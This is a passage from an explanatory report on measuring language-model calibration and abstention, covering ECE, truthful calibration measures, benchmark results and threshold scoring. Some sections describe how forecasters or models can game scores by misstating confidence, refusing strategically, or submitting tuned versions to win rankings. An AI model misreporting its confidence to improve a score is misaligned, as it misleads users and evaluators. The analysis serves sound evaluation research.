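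On a limited number of questions, a forecaster who always reports the same probability can get a lower ECE than one who reports honestly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which every event has a different probability, and these probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows the probabilities and reports them, while another always reports 0.5.

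In its original form, ECE compares each distinct reported probability with how often the event happened when that probability was reported. The honest forecaster reports each probability only once, so ECE compares a number such as 0.41 with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The gap is always at least one third and averages about 0.48. The constant forecaster's outcomes all fall in one group. Over 1,000 events, roughly half will happen, and the gap averages about 0.013. Even someone who always reported 0.51, which is slightly miscalibrated, would have a lower ECE than the honest forecaster. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with an expected score of 0.241 for the honest forecaster and 0.25 for the constant one.

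Binning reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If a tester draws 200 questions at random from the earlier half-easy, half-hard pool, the expected ECE is about 0.030 for the honest reports and 0.028 for the constant ones. The honest score is slightly worse because chance can separate confidence from accuracy in each of two groups, whereas those errors partly cancel when all the reports fall in one group. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, for ECE and the other calibration measures then in use, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

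The number of questions strongly affects ECE. Xi and colleagues' activation formula had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, but its ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 on ten random samples of 500. The Brier score was steadier. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a language model's average ECE fell from 0.263 on samples of 50 questions to 0.240 on samples of 500. When two tests differ in length, the difference between their published ECEs may therefore be due to length rather than calibration.

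The number of bins also affects the measured calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that too few bins hide real miscalibration by averaging it away, while too many turn random variation into apparent error. When Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, switching from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the apparent relationship between calibration and prediction quality.

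### Calibration measures that don't punish honesty

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the real chances gets the best expected result by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea for forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast. Proper scores are truthful, but they aren't calibration measures, because a calibrated forecaster's loss doesn't shrink towards zero as the test gets longer. Someone who reports 50% for fair coin flips is perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score stays at 0.25 however many flips there are.

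Haghtalab and colleagues show how a forecaster can exploit ordinary calibration measures such as ECE. Suppose events come in threes: a fair coin flip, then something that certainly won't happen, then something that certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%, but usually has a small error because the coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. A strategic forecaster also reports 50% for the coin, then reports 50% for the impossible event if it landed heads or for the certain event if it landed tails. Exactly half of their 50% forecasts come true, and their ECE is zero.

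As a remedy, Haghtalab and colleagues propose measuring calibration on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so it is harder to cancel them. Honest reporting then comes within a constant factor of the best possible result.

Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness for tests in which the system makes all its reports without seeing any outcomes. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows:

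1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the reports into those below it and those at or above it.
2. In each group, add up the stated probabilities and subtract the number of events that happened.
3. Square the two differences, add them, and divide by the square of the total number of reports.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

The expected result has two parts. The first depends on the gap between the reports and the true chances, and is zero for an honest forecaster. The second comes from random variation in the outcomes and does not depend on the reports. Under ordinary binned measures, a forecaster can reduce the random part by pooling reports into fewer groups. Pooling has no effect on it here, because the variances of independent events add up to the same total however they are grouped.

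On 200 questions from the half-easy, half-hard pool, the expected error is 0.00075 for the honest reports, 0.0012 for the constant one and about 0.034 for the overconfident ones. The honest reports now score best, but the constant report still scores far better than the overconfident ones, even though the overconfident reports had a better Brier score. This is because the error measures calibration and gives little weight to how informative the reports are, so it can replace ECE but not a proper score.

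Confidence reports need one more correction because a system chooses the answer it rates. Suppose three possible answers have chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A system that picks the least likely answer and honestly states 10% adds less random variation than one that picks the most likely and states 50%, so its measured error is lower. To correct for this, Lu and colleagues add the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions, to the measured error. The addition is tiny on a long test but enough to make choosing the most likely answer the best policy.

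Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that when a forecaster sees each outcome before the next report, no exactly truthful measure can also tend to zero for every calibrated forecaster and stay above zero for every miscalibrated one. In their simplest example, say, 20 fair coin flips come before 20 events that are certain to happen. About once in a million times, every flip comes up tails. The honest forecaster's twenty 50% forecasts have then all failed, which looks like terrible calibration. A dishonest forecaster who kept reporting 50% for the certain events would have a perfectly calibrated record. Any measure that can detect good calibration from the record alone must score the dishonest forecaster better in this case.

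This illustration assumes that the order of events doesn't affect the measure, but the full proof doesn't need that assumption. The practical damage is small because opportunities to gain from dishonesty are so rare. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. The result doesn't affect an ordinary benchmark that asks a model each question in a fresh conversation, but it could matter for a system that learns whether its earlier answers were right and remembers its record.

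### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published by ffrench-Constant and colleagues in July 2026, tested 15 models from three companies three times on the same 200 questions. The questions were split equally among precise arithmetic, spatial puzzles, recall of words from books, and unknowable facts. The table compares the scores of the top entries and the five models that did worse than random guessing with what each would have scored by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence.

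| Entry | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant report at own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
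| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column shows that although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score, Gemini's score comes more from accuracy and Claude's more from its confidence reports. Two of the five models that scored worse than the guesser, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still gave reports that were better than a constant report. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its own baseline.

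Over-hedging on the unknowable questions probably added relatively little to the strong models' loss. If a model stated 25% confidence on these questions but got 45% of them right, over-hedging would add 0.04 to its loss on each one and 0.01 to its score on the whole test. That is small compared with the loss from overconfidence in the weaker models, but it is about a tenth of the winning score.

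How refusals are scored also affects the results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence, which has an expected loss of 0.1875. An honest answer has a higher expected loss when its chance of being right is between 25% and 75%, so a model would score better by refusing such questions. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Many of the refusals came from models declining to reproduce copyrighted text, which has little to do with confidence.

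The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It shows that a person can do about as well as the best models on this test, but not that those models have overtaken people. An earlier version on the ConfidenceBench website had 100 questions and a different scoring system. On that version, the human tester scored 397, while the best of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. The gap has closed since then, but the changes to the test make it impossible to tell by how much. All three companies have released newer models since the 2026 test, so its ranking is not a guide to the best systems now available.

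### How much of a gap is luck

The error margins published with the ConfidenceBench scores show how much each model's result varied between its three runs. They don't include the often larger variation that would come from using a different set of 200 questions. If the losses on individual questions have a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the average is s/√n for n independent questions. With *s* at about 0.2, a plausible value for the leading models, 200 questions give a standard error of 0.014, which equals the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Standard.

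A tester who runs the same 200 questions three times should average the three losses for each question before computing the standard error. Treating the 600 replies as independent results could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.7, because repeated runs don't add new questions.

Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise than these figures suggest, because hard questions tend to raise both losses. The tester subtracts one system's loss from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) uses this method for two models whose losses had a correlation of 0.969. At that correlation, the standard error of the difference is about a quarter of that of either score.

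*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes another option, the bootstrap. The tester shifts the differences so that their average is zero, draws 10,000 random samples from them with replacement, and counts how often a sample's average is at least as large as the real one. If that rarely happens, luck is an unlikely explanation for the real difference. Both methods assume that the questions are independent, so twenty questions about the same passage or news event should count as one group.

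When two systems give the same answers and differ only in confidence, the noise in comparing their scores is limited. If they report *a* and *b*, the difference between their Brier losses takes one of two values, depending on whether the answer is right. These values are 2|a − b| apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is at most |a − b|. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses this limit to show that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Detecting a gap of 0.005 would take about 1,600 questions. The winner of a football forecasting contest described in the paper led by 0.002.

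This limit doesn't apply when the systems give different answers, because one may be confidently right where the other is confidently wrong. Comparing such systems usually takes more questions.

### What a ranking rewards

A strictly proper rule doesn't ensure honest reporting when only the top scorer wins. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 80% in their view.

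In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their reported probabilities towards 0 or 1. Forecasters with well-calibrated beliefs can then look overconfident, so apparent overconfidence on a leaderboard may be an effect of the competition.

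Long tests don't remove the incentive to misstate confidence. Suppose eleven systems give the same answers to 200 questions, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and ten of the systems honestly state 80% for every answer. If the eleventh does the same, they all tie, and a random draw for first place gives it a 9% chance of winning. If it states 81%, it wins outright whenever more than 161 answers are right, which happens about 40% of the time, and its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0001. The gain comes from differing from the other systems, so stating 79% would work almost as well, and a ranking can therefore reward over-hedging too.

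Real competitors do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". An AI developer could do something similar by testing several prompts or versions and submitting the one most likely to rank first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says it is unclear whether current models adopt such strategies themselves.

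Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest whose winner depends only on the reports and outcomes can make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, the first forecaster's chance can be

½ + ½ × (second forecaster's Brier loss − first forecaster's Brier loss)

The forecaster who believes 80% then expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they report honestly and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%. The drawback is that the winner is chosen almost at random. With many independent events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

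Declaring a tie whenever the paired difference could be due to chance is more practical than choosing the winner by lot, which few benchmarks are likely to do. A lead of 0.0001 would then give no advantage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also recommends scoring forecasters over several separate periods, because a risky strategy that succeeds once is unlikely to succeed every time.

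### Reporting checklist

A published score is much easier to check and compare if the tester includes:

- the full prompt, the confidence scale and the number of runs
- the scoring rule, with the ceiling if it is a clipped log score
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies, and the loss assigned to each
- accuracy, the average loss, and the loss from always stating that accuracy
- for each confidence figure, how many answers received it and how many of those were right
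- the paired difference from each close rival, with a standard error calculated over questions

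## Scoring the choice between answering and abstaining

A tester can score a system's choice between answering and saying "I don't know" much as they would score a confidence percentage. Most tests of abstention award points instead of counting losses, so a higher score is better.

### Why accuracy favours guessing

Accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A system with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best policy under this scoring, whatever the system believes about the answer key, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of matching the key and an abstention never matches it.

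Kalai and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, this time on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstains much more often, and the older o4-mini again had higher accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0%. But when the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

Few benchmarks correct for this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten from influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing factual errors. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that guessing at random on a four-option test such as MMLU earns an average of 0.25 per question, while declining to answer earns nothing.

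### The threshold rule

The remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a number t between 0 and 1, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A system with a chance p of being right then expects this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score if p is above the confidence threshold t and lowers it if p is below t. The idea goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

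With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a system is 60% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
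| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Another version gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. It favours the same decisions because it multiplies every score by 1 − t and adds t. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their prompts because "abstaining earns 75% credit" is easier to understand than a penalty.

On the first scale, the average score over a test is the share of questions answered multiplied by (a − t)/(1 − t), where a is the accuracy of the answers given. A negative average therefore means that a was below t and the system would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

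Errors in the answer key limit how high the threshold can go. If 2.8% of the keys are wrong, which is the rate found for TriviaQA, a flawless system that answers every question has 97.2% of its answers marked right. At t = 0.99, each answer marked wrong loses 99 points, so this system would average about −1.8 points per question.

### Proper scores as mixtures of thresholds

Suppose a system reports a confidence c, and a program releases its answer whenever c is above t. The threshold score is then a proper scoring rule for c, since an honest report always leads to the best decision. But it isn't strictly proper, because at t = 0.75, a system that is 80% likely to be right scores the same whether it reports 80% or 99%.

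Averaging over all thresholds removes these ties. Give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) and add up the scores. The program abstains at every threshold above c and scores 0 there, so only the thresholds from 0 to c count:

Right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
Wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

Each total is the score for the answer (one point if right, zero if wrong) minus the Brier loss. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this proof, and Damani and colleagues use the same total as a training reward.

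The earlier link between the Brier score and users' decisions rests on the same theorem by Schervish. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) states the theorem in terms of thresholds: proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of threshold scores, apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right. That term appears here because an abstention earns nothing even if the withheld answer was right.

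The mixture also explains the size of the penalty for a misreport. If a system is 60% likely to be right but reports 95%, the program makes the wrong decision at every threshold t between 0.6 and 0.95, and the right one at all other thresholds. Each wrong decision adds a weighted loss of 2(t − 0.6). Integrating this over that range gives 0.35², or 0.1225, which is the excess Brier loss.

### What a single threshold misses

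A test with one threshold checks only one of these decisions. Suppose two systems give the same answers to 1,000 questions. Half of the answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half 55%. One system can tell the two halves apart, while the other reports 75% confidence in every answer.

| Score | Tells them apart | Always 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
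| Threshold 0.75 (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.188 |

At t = 0.5, both systems answer every question and get the same score. Someone who needs 90% accuracy would receive 1,000 answers from either system, a quarter of them wrong, with no sign of which are doubtful. If the first system reported its confidence in each answer, they could keep the 500 good answers and discard the rest.

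A single threshold can also miss over-hedging. A system that is right 95% of the time but only 60% confident still answers at t = 0.5 and loses nothing. At t = 0.75 it abstains and gives up an average of 0.8 points per question. The test rewards appropriate hedging only if the threshold falls between the system's confidence and its real chance of being right.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

A system can adjust to a penalty only if it is told what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the marking scheme to each question, which they call an open rubric. At t = 0.75, the prompt instructs the model to abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right, and states that abstaining earns 75% credit. At t = 0, the prompt instructs the model to make its best guess.

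They tested how this changes a developer's incentives by applying a consistency check to four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Errors cost 1, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
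|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check prevents many errors but lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. It raises the score in every case when the rule is stated. The second column is a slightly different test, because when the prompt tells the model to guess, the check picks the better of two answers and never abstains. Those gains therefore come from a second attempt at the question.

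Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a one-point penalty for errors, all four models scored higher when they were told about it, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The results were worse at higher penalties. With the rule stated and a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores alone can't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or didn't apply the threshold to their estimates.

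### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon tried to separate those explanations using open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training. With Kalai and colleagues' wording at t = 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of 500 factual questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

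That jump had almost nothing to do with the threshold, although it looks like caution. With the extra line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when a higher threshold should raise it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

Abstention was already at 93% at t = 0.5 with the extra line, so it had little room to rise. But in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, Moon found that the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 points.

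Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold in the prompt changes its estimate of its chance of being right. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%.

One possible explanation is that the models lacked good estimates of their chances of being right, so Moon showed them their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds.

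These results come from testing open models on short factual questions. Most of the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none had more than 32 billion. The stronger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Moon's findings are therefore better evidence that a high abstention rate can mislead than that the best current systems can't follow a rule.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found similar rigidity in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Their test, RiskEval, varies the stated penalty per error from 0.1 to 100 points, which corresponds to confidence thresholds for answering from 9% to 99%. The models abstained at nearly the same low rate at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

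Stated confidence still helped predict abstention in all four models tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, even after the researchers controlled for a second measure of confidence. A model can decline the questions it is least sure about without adjusting its cut-off when the penalty changes. The cut-off can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

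### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can have a separate program apply the threshold instead of relying on the model to do it. The model answers every question and supplies a confidence signal, and the program withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. This guarantees that the system never answers more questions as t rises, but it can still score poorly.

Wang and colleagues tried this with stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It improved all ten models' scores when the penalty was 10 or more. After scaling to offset the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, largely because their confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

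Moon used a different signal, the recalibrated probability that the model assigned to "correct" when it judged its earlier answer in a fresh conversation. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line for the 12 main models. Gains are on the scale where abstaining earns t.

| Threshold | Share answered, "I abstain" line | Share answered, outside threshold | Gain over always abstaining, "I abstain" line | Gain, outside threshold |
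|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A perfect selector, which would release every right answer and no wrong ones, would have gained 0.237 at the lowest threshold and 0.047 at the highest, so even the best of these results missed most of the possible gain.

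The recalibration in that comparison used labelled answers from the same pool of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular subjects to obscure ones, the system answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75. It scored below always abstaining, and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. When the recalibration was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still beat the line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. An outside threshold can therefore be safe or harmful on new questions, depending on whether the recalibrated confidence is too low or too high.

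Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found the same problem with a better signal. They trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were right. On TriviaQA, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, this raised the average share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the judge beat the simpler filter but still scored slightly below always abstaining, partly because strict automatic marking rejected some right answers. Correcting the cases that a person had reviewed brought the score close to zero, so it remains unclear whether answering was better than abstaining on NQ-Open.

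### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training could teach the model to apply the threshold itself. Jiayun Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025 by putting a different threshold in each prompt and rewarding the model with the matching threshold score. The trained model made errors at about the same rate whatever threshold it received. They traced the failure to a step in the training method.

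Group Relative Policy Optimization has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model gives four right answers and four wrong ones.

- At t = 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1.
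- At t = 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1.

The much larger penalty has disappeared. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards, and He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare. They therefore left out the division, which makes the adjusted rewards in the second case 5 and −5. To stop the largest penalties from destabilizing training, they gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies all three rewards by the same positive number.

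The resulting model, with 4 billion parameters, responded clearly to the threshold. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks went from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers went from about 68% to 81%, which is short of the 90% requested. On two tests of factual knowledge, a 30-billion-parameter version still scored lower, averaged over all thresholds, than it would have by always abstaining. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

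They compared this direct approach with Damani and colleagues' method, which trains a model to state its confidence. For that method, they applied an outside threshold to the stated confidence. The direct approach scored better overall at 30 billion parameters (0.261 against 0.236) but worse at 4 billion (0.214 against 0.235), so neither has a consistent advantage so far.

Terven and colleagues also trained models on stated thresholds, with inconclusive results. They gave a reward of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. These rewards differ by 1 whatever t is, so if no reply in a group abstains, subtracting the group's average reward removes t. Nearly the same failure occurred when He and colleagues used these rewards throughout training. But Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000, so the choice of rewards may not be the main reason for the difference.

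Trained abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, although the lower threshold should have led to more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon asked it to reply in a few words. A developer who trains a model this way should test it with thresholds and wordings that weren't used in training.

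### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a public benchmark that penalizes errors, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. The prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty. The model has to guess how cautious to be, so a low score may partly reflect a wrong guess about the scoring.

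Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a system that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty in a future version. That would make always abstaining less competitive, but it would also lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third and so reward more guessing.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a score of 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

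The two figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply that about 12% of its replies were wrong. The same replies would score about 43 if the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 1, and about −29 if it were 9. The model might abstain more if the prompt stated those penalties, but a test with a single threshold can't show whether it would.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't fully right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the main score, but its figures imply a hallucination rate of more than 50%. The rate is a poor guide by itself because a system can reach 0% by never answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%.

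Combining accuracy with this rate can have an odd effect. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, the company's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If the index simply adds the two rates at those weights, they contribute

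10 × 0.79 + 5 × 9/21 = 10.04

If the model then answers one of the nine correctly instead of abstaining, they contribute

10 × 0.80 + 5 × 8/20 = 10.00

An extra right answer lowered the total because it left fewer abstentions to set against the same 12 errors. The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this fault and would rise by one point.

### When to ask for a probability and when for an abstention

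A program can apply any threshold to a reported probability to decide whether to abstain, but an abstention shows only that the system put its confidence below one threshold. Probabilities are therefore more useful when users have different stakes, when the stakes may change, or when the goal is to find out whether a system over-hedges.

Abstaining makes more sense when a doubtful answer would do harm even with a warning attached, because some users disregard low-confidence warnings, as Kalai and colleagues point out. It also suits a system that passes difficult questions to a person or a stronger model. If a product lets the model only answer or decline, a test should include that choice, because good confidence figures don't guarantee that the model will use them to decide whether to answer.

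A developer who knows how harmful an error would be can often use both a reported probability and an abstention threshold. The model gives its answer and a probability, and a program recalibrates the probability using labelled questions like those the system will face, then applies the threshold. If the model has to decide whether to answer, the prompt should state the threshold and how to abstain.

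Anyone testing how a model chooses between answering and abstaining should use several thresholds and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Ravikumar recommends scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For each threshold, readers also need the share of questions answered, the accuracy of those answers, and the score for always abstaining. If the share answered doesn't change as the threshold rises, the tester should check whether the reply instructions are causing the abstentions.

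## Scoring hedges put into words

A tester can score "80%" as soon as they know whether the answer is right. To score "probably" or "I may be wrong", they must first decide whose interpretation to use when converting the words into a number, which claim the words cover, and who judges whether that claim is true.

### Whose reading gives the number

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the system calls it "probably" right. Three readers take the word to mean 55%, 70% and 85%. These readings average 70%, but their expected Brier losses are 0.2325, 0.21 and 0.2325, which average 0.225. The ambiguity therefore adds 0.015 to the expected loss, about as much as a 12-point error in a stated percentage. In general, the added loss is the squared error of the average reading plus the variance of the readings, so a tester who scores only the average reading misses the variance. Under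 the log score, the same three readings raise the expected loss from 0.611 to an average of 0.651.

Even a single reader usually takes a hedged phrase to mean a range of confidence levels. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages read 80 hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini and gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer might express. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, and some readers' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. The real disagreement may be larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who put the minimum for a strong phrase below 40% or the maximum for a weak one above 60%, which removed three of the ten Hindi readers.

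*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to convert phrases into numbers. A tester can look them up in a table of human ratings, fit a mapping to a small set of rated examples, or ask another language model to interpret each phrase in context. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a table from a 1990 work by Thomas Wallsten, which puts "likely" and "probable" at 0.75, "good chance" at 0.65 and "possible" at 0.3. A table is easy to check but covers few phrases. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, the best automatic method found similar phrases that people had already rated and averaged those ratings. Its estimates differed from people's average rating by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.183 for a language model fine-tuned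 for the task.

After this conversion, the models' hedges on multiple-choice questions were better calibrated than their stated percentages, possibly because the percentages bunch near 100, while people rarely read a hedge as complete certainty. Confidence computed from token probabilities or repeated answers was better calibrated than either.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

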